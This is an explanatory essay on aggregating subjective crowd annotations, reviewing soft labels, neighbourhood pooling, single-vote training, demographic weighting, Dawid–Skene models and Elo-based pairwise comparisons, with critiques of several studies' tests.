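With three raters, the true mean is highest if every comment offends 22% of the population. The mean can reach 25% only with at least five raters. If the whole population votes, the true mean is highest when an eighth of the comments offend everybody and the rest offend just under half of the population.

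An overall agreement rate isn't enough to recover the average rating from the voted labels either. With three raters, the average equals the share of comments voted "toxic", plus a third of the share voted "not toxic" with one dissenter, minus a third of the share voted "toxic" with one dissenter. In the 10,000-comment example this is 20% + (30% − 15%)/3 = 25%. If the publisher reports only that 45% of panels split, the average could be anywhere from 21.7% to 35%. The publisher could easily report the split separately for each label, which would make the average recoverable.

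If nobody kept the individual ratings, collecting new ones is better than trying to correct the old labels. One new rating on each of 1,000 randomly chosen comments gives an unbiased estimate of the dataset's mean with a standard error of about 1.4 points. Cheng and colleagues argue that benchmark datasets should include the individual labels as a rule, since later users can always aggregate them. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) adds that classifiers already produce a probability for every answer, so training them on a single answer per item discards information they could have learned.

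### Borrowing ratings from similar items

The average of three ratings for one comment in the Beta(1,3) dataset is typically off by 22 percentage points. Ignoring the ratings and guessing 25% for every comment would be slightly more accurate, with a typical error of 19 points.

Combining the two is more accurate still. If the researcher knows how p varies across the dataset, the best estimate for a comment with m yeses out of k is (m + 1)/(k + 4), as if every panel had one extra yes and three extra noes. With three raters, the possible estimates are 14%, 29%, 43% and 57%, and the typical error falls to 15 points. The estimates still average 25% over the dataset, but for individual comments they are biased towards that average. A comment that 90% of people find toxic gets an estimate of 53% on average.

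Weerasooriya, Liu and Homan (2020), in *Neighborhood-based Pooling for Population-level Label Distribution Learning*, use a more flexible version of this idea. They treat each item's ratings as a small sample of a population's opinions, and assume that items with similar answers probably mean similar things to people. For each item, their method finds all the other items whose distribution of answers is within a set distance, then replaces the item's distribution with that of the whole neighbourhood. An earlier method by Liu and colleagues sorted items into a limited number of clusters instead.

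The reported improvement is large, but the test is flawed because the pooled model had to predict pooled labels. On one question about 2,000 job-related tweets, pooling cut a neural network's KL divergence (a measure of the gap between two sets of answer shares) from 1.088 to 0.021. But the median tweet shared its labels with 967 of the 1,000 training tweets, so nearly all the tweets had nearly the same label, which is easy to predict. In a dataset of facial expressions, the typical neighbourhood contained all 1,250 training images, so pooling erased any difference between the labels of happy and angry faces.

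Weerasooriya, Luger and colleagues (2023), in *Subjective Crowd Disagreements for Subjective Data*, introduced CrowdOpinion, which can also use the text of the items to decide which ones to pool. They describe comparing its predictions with each item's own ratings, a much better test. Lower figures are better:

| Dataset | Ratings per item | KL divergence, no pooling | KL divergence, best pooling |
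|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook reactions to posts | about 862 | 0.857 | 0.680 |
| Reddit comments, 28 emotions | about 4 | 2.011 | 1.987 |
| Job tweets, point of view | 10 | 1.092 | 0.427 |
| Job tweets, employment status | 10 | 1.088 | 0.499 |
| Job tweets, 12 kinds of event | 10 | 1.462 | 0.823 |
| Posts, was offence intended? | about 3 | 0.889 | 0.860 |

Pooling helped most with ten ratings per item and least with three or four, although one would expect it to be most needed when ratings are few. Those two small gains may be partly luck, because the last column shows the best of many pooling methods. Test items with three or four ratings also provide a noisy standard for judging predictions. Including the text made little difference overall.

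But it made a large difference to some items. One Facebook post reported on the search for a child taken into the water, and 795 people reacted with "sad". The model gave "sad" a share of 91% when CrowdOpinion pooled posts by their reactions alone, but 17% or less when it also used the text. Pooling can therefore erase a clear opinion about an unusual item, and there is little reason to use it when an item already has hundreds of ratings.

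*DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), a competition entry on learning from disagreement, trained on each sentence pair's own soft label and used the clusters only to push predictions into a plausible range. It took this more cautious approach because its dataset had only four ratings per pair, and it says that cluster pooling works well with five to ten.

### Training on one vote at a time

A developer who wants a model to predict opinion can also train it on the individual votes, without estimating anything for each item first. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) tested two ways of doing this on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small images with many human labels each. The first method, multipass, shuffles an image's votes and uses a different one on each pass through the data until it has used them all. The second draws one vote at random on each pass.

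Training on randomly drawn single votes gives the same expected loss as training on soft labels. The usual loss is −log q, where q is the probability the model gives to the label. If 70% of people say "cat" and 30% say "dog", a random vote has an expected loss of −0.7 log q(cat) − 0.3 log q(dog), which is also the loss for the soft label. In both cases, the expected loss is lowest when the model predicts 70% "cat" and 30% "dog". The only difference is that single votes add random noise to each training step.

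The table shows the models' average loss on new images when each training image had only a few votes:

| Votes per image | Soft labels | Multipass | Random draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.586 | 0.565 | 0.560 |
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.537 | 0.549 |
| 25 | 0.539 | 0.512 | 0.517 |
| 50 | 0.563 | 0.524 | 0.529 |

Individual votes did better in every row, but each figure is an average of only five training runs. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh acknowledge that none of the differences would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. The loss also rises between 25 and 50 votes in every column. More data shouldn't cause that, so chance affects these figures about as much as the choice of method does.

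Both methods beat majority voting by much more than they differ from each other. With all the votes available, soft labels gave a loss of 0.510 and random draws 0.505, against 0.728 for majority-vote labels. The majority-vote model picked the most common answer 85.7% of the time, almost as often as the soft-label model (86.9%), so its extra loss came mostly from overconfidence. The images show objects such as cats and dogs, and most of them have a right answer. With subjective labels, where people disagree more, overconfidence should increase the loss more.

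A developer who trains on randomly drawn votes needs to draw new ones for each pass through the data. When Gheibi and Ghazizadeh kept each drawn vote for 50 passes instead of one, the loss rose from 0.503 to 0.669, probably because the model could memorise individual votes.

### Weighting an unrepresentative pool

Averaging all the ratings recovers only the mean of the rater pool. Fleisig and colleagues point out that with a small panel, an item is also less likely to reach anyone with the background to recognise what it means.

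Survey researchers correct an unrepresentative sample with weights. Each rating's weight is its group's share of the population divided by the group's share of the pool. Suppose the population is half lenient and half strict, but two thirds of the pool is lenient. Lenient ratings get a weight of 0.5/0.667 = 0.75 and strict ratings a weight of 0.5/0.333 = 1.5. If 20% of lenient and 50% of strict people would call a comment toxic, the population mean is 35%. The plain average is 30%, and the weighted average is 35%.

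Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima (2023) prove in *Mitigating Voter Attribute Bias for Fair Opinion Aggregation* that this estimate is unbiased if the raters are typical of their groups. They use "majority voting" to mean the share of votes for each answer, so their good results for weighted majority voting are results for a weighted average. They weight each item's ratings separately, which requires at least one rater from every group on every item. With small panels, it is easier to average each group's ratings over the whole dataset and then combine the group averages, which works if the researcher assigns raters to items at random.

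Weighting also works for training data. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, simulated lenient and strict raters for 3,000 tweets, starting from real ratings. In one dataset, each tweet had six lenient ratings but only three strict ones. Their method, PAIR, copies the three strict ratings so that both groups have six. In predicting offensive language, a model trained on the copied data was about as well calibrated as one trained on six uncopied ratings from each group. A model trained without the copies gave less accurate probabilities as the difference between the groups' ratings grew.

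The models' F1 scores, which depend only on yes/no predictions, hardly differed. A developer who checked only those scores wouldn't have noticed that the rater pool was unrepresentative.

Copying didn't improve calibration for hate speech, which made up only 16.7% of the ratings. Eckman and colleagues suspect that the rarity of the label and the design of the simulation were responsible. The benchmark may also have contributed. They simulate the groups by adding and subtracting up to 30 points from a tweet's original share of yeses, but a share can't go below zero. A tweet that starts at 5% becomes 0% for lenient people and 35% for strict people, a population mean of 17.5%. As described, their calibration measure still compares the model with the original 5%, so a model that learns the simulated population correctly gets a worse score. Copying did help on tweets where opinion was close to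 even, which don't have this problem.

Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because counting a rating twice adds no new information. With weights of 1 and 2, the nine ratings per tweet give about the same precision as eight equally weighted ones. Weighting also corrects only for the traits the researcher has recorded. If crowdworkers are less easily offended than other people of the same age, sex and education, weighting by those traits won't remove the difference. The earlier finding that most disagreement lies within demographic groups is a reason to expect such differences.

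### Dawid–Skene and the treatment of dissent

The 1979 Dawid–Skene model also uses every rating, but it assumes that each item has one true answer. It starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the vote shares, and uses this guess to estimate how often each rater gives each answer when a given answer is true. It then uses these error rates to update the probability that each answer is true for each item. It repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

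Ueda and colleagues give the example of ten raters who are each right 90% of the time, six of whom say yes and four no. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the earlier formula for a majority that wins by two votes puts the probability of a true yes at 98.8%. That is correct when the question has a true answer, such as whether a photo shows a shoe. When the label is subjective, 98.8% is a very bad estimate of the share of the population that would say yes, because only 60% of the panel did.

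The error rates cause a second problem. If some raters regularly object to comments that most others accept, the model estimates a high false-alarm rate for them and gives their objections less weight on all other comments. A majority vote at least counts every rater equally. On CrowdOpinion's datasets, training on Dawid–Skene labels often gave by far the worst predictions of the answer shares. Weerasooriya and colleagues suggest this is because the model is designed to eliminate disagreement and has too few ratings per person to estimate error rates well.

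Ueda and colleagues' Soft Dawid–Skene replaces the one true answer with a true share, Z. A rater then says yes with probability

Z · a + (1 − Z) · b

where a is the rater's probability of saying yes if the true answer is entirely yes, and b is the same probability if it is entirely no. Someone who answers at random has a = b = 0.5, so their ratings have no influence on Z.

In a simulation with 1,000 raters who all rated 100 items, the average error was 0.016 for the soft model, 0.021 for the plain share of votes and 0.414 for the original model. The original model did no better than a majority vote, which would have been off by about 0.41 because most of the true shares were close to one half. The soft model's small advantage over the plain share of votes is less impressive because the data were generated from its own formula, with raters who erred about 10% of the time.

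The formula also can't always distinguish errors from opinions. If 26% of a comment's ratings are yes, the true share might be 26% with no errors, or 20% with raters giving the wrong answer 10% of the time. Which estimate the model produces depends partly on its starting assumptions. If it assumes errors that nobody made, it moves the estimate away from one half, as a majority vote does.

Ueda and colleagues correct an unbalanced pool by fitting the soft model to each group separately and combining the results in the population's proportions. With 200 raters from one group and 400 from another, this beat the weighted average once there were at least 150 items, all rated by everyone. They also tested it on the Moral Machine data, in which people choose whom a self-driving car should save. The 1,853 raters gave about ten answers each. Men and women didn't differ noticeably, so Ueda and colleagues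 altered some answers to create a difference and then removed half of the women's ratings. The weighted average had the lowest error however large they made the difference. Most annotation datasets also have few ratings per person, so the weighted average, which is simpler, is usually the better choice.

### Comparing items in pairs

Narimanzadeh and colleagues propose changing the question instead of the arithmetic. Their raters see two comments and say which is more toxic.

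In their model, a comment is a long list of features, such as the number of swear words. Each rater gives every feature a personal weight, and the perceived strength of toxicity is the weighted sum:

θ = X₁ω₁ + X₂ω₂ + …

People disagree about θ because their weights differ. They can also disagree about the label because of the personal thresholds described earlier. If two people both perceive a comment's strength as 0.5, and their thresholds are 0.2 and 0.8, one says yes and the other says no. But if they compare that comment with one they both perceive as 0.9, both choose the second. Comparisons therefore remove the effect of different thresholds, but not of different weights.

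*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found that people judging how well captions fitted images were faster and agreed more with one another when they compared two options than when they rated each one directly. To compare agreement fairly, the study converted each person's direct ratings into comparisons, leaving out ties.

To turn comparisons into scores, Narimanzadeh and colleagues use Elo ratings, best known from chess. Every comment starts at zero. Before comments A and B meet, their ratings predict the probability that the rater will pick A:

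E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

(The paper prints the two ratings in the opposite order, which would make the stronger comment the likely loser.) After the comparison, A's rating changes by c(S − E), where S is 1 if the rater picks A, 0 if the rater picks B and 0.5 for a tie, and c sets the step size. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

With c = 30, if two comments both start at zero, the winner gains 15 points and the loser drops 15. If A is 400 points ahead, E is 0.91, so another win adds 2.7 points to A's rating, while a loss subtracts 27.3. Narimanzadeh and colleagues recommend running through all the comparisons several times in random order until the ratings settle. Comments that finish above zero get the label "toxic".

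### The simulation

Narimanzadeh and colleagues tested the method on 512 simulated items and 100 simulated raters. The items' true strengths followed a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the correct label was yes for strengths above 0. In the baseline, thresholds and perceptions each had a standard deviation of 0.5, and raters declared a tie if two items seemed less than 0.5 apart. Three random raters voted on each item, giving 1,536 votes, while the number of comparisons varied. The researchers ran each setting 25 times and compared the methods by F1 score, which combines the share of yes labels that are correct with the share of true yeses that the method finds.

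- **Thresholds.** The more the raters' thresholds differed, the greater the advantage of comparisons.
- **Perceptions.** When raters perceived the same item very differently, the two methods tied at equal numbers of tasks. Comparisons pulled ahead only when there were more of them than votes.
- **Spam.** Random answers had the same effect, with a tie at equal numbers and an advantage for comparisons as their number grew.
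- **Ties.** Allowing ties helped comparisons until the cutoff reached about 0.8, then hurt them. At a cutoff of 2, raters can't distinguish an item at the 16th percentile from one at the 84th. (The paper says the 3rd and 97th, which would take a cutoff of nearly 4.)

Comparisons require more reading than the same number of votes, because each task has two items. With 1,536 comparisons, each item appears six times on average, compared with three times in 1,536 votes. Narimanzadeh and colleagues consider equal numbers the worst case for comparisons, because voting usually stops at three votes per item. But a researcher who can collect more comparisons can also collect more votes. The team tested larger numbers of both with widely spread thresholds, and comparisons still did better than the same number of votes, by a slightly smaller margin.

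In another test, half of the items had a feature that should have been irrelevant, such as the author's race in a profile photo, but that lowered their perceived strength by about 0.78 on average. Both methods gave these items too few yes labels, but the error was generally smaller with comparisons.

This result may be largely due to scoring only the items with the feature. Elo ratings always average zero, so lowering the ratings of half the items raises those of the other half. If the feature simply shifts the perceived strength, a large number of comparisons should give a yes to about 35% of the items with the feature and 65% of those without it. Three-person votes should give a yes to about 24% and 50%, respectively, and the correct share is 50% for both groups. Comparisons would then reduce the error on the first group from 26 points to 15, but add a 15-point error on the second. The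 gap between the groups would be 30 points, slightly larger than the 26 points with voting.

The simulation measures only whether each item ends up on the right side of zero, not the error in a mean, so it also can't test the claim that dropping minority ratings moves the estimated mean. With three yes/no ratings, rounding the average to the nearest whole number always gives the same label as a majority vote, so the two would have identical F1 scores. The benefits in the simulation come from asking a different question, not from keeping ratings that a vote would have dropped.

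### The Twitter study

Narimanzadeh and colleagues also collected real comparisons of 41 Twitter conversations about climate change. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw two conversations at a time and chose the one with more disagreement among its participants, or called them equal. Two workers judged each of the 820 possible pairs, for 1,640 judgements, and no worker made more than 50 of them.

To find out how many comparisons a larger project would need, the researchers calculated Elo ratings from all 1,640 judgements, then checked how well random subsets reproduced the resulting labels. The number of comparisons needed for the same accuracy grew roughly in proportion to N log N, where N is the number of items. The number of possible pairs grows with N², so the method is practical for far larger datasets than comparing every pair would be.

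It is still expensive. Narimanzadeh and colleagues estimate that labelling 1,000 such conversations with an F1 score of 0.8 would take nearly 16,000 comparisons, or $3,200 at the 20 cents they paid for each, while collecting three votes per conversation would take 3,000 tasks. That F1 score measures agreement with the method's own full results, not with the population's opinion. Nobody voted on the conversations, so we can't tell from the study which method is more accurate. They say that a survey large enough to settle this was beyond the scope of their work.

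### What Elo ratings leave out

An Elo rating describes a comment's position relative to the others in the dataset. The ratings always average zero, so roughly half of the comments will usually be rated above zero, whether they come from a friendly gardening forum or a hostile political one. Narimanzadeh and colleagues suggest linking two datasets by comparing a few comments from one with comments from the other. These comparisons can show which forum is more toxic, but not how many people object to a typical comment in either.

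Comparisons can't provide p, the share of the population that objects to a comment, because p depends on people's thresholds for objecting, which comparisons were designed to remove. If everyone became more tolerant by the same amount, the average threshold would rise and p would fall for every comment, but people would still pick the same comment from each pair. This is an advantage when the goal is to rank comments by perceived strength.

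A researcher could convert Elo ratings into shares of yes ratings by collecting yes/no ratings for some of the comments and fitting a curve. But if those comments are a random sample, the average of their yes/no ratings estimates the dataset's mean without any comparisons.
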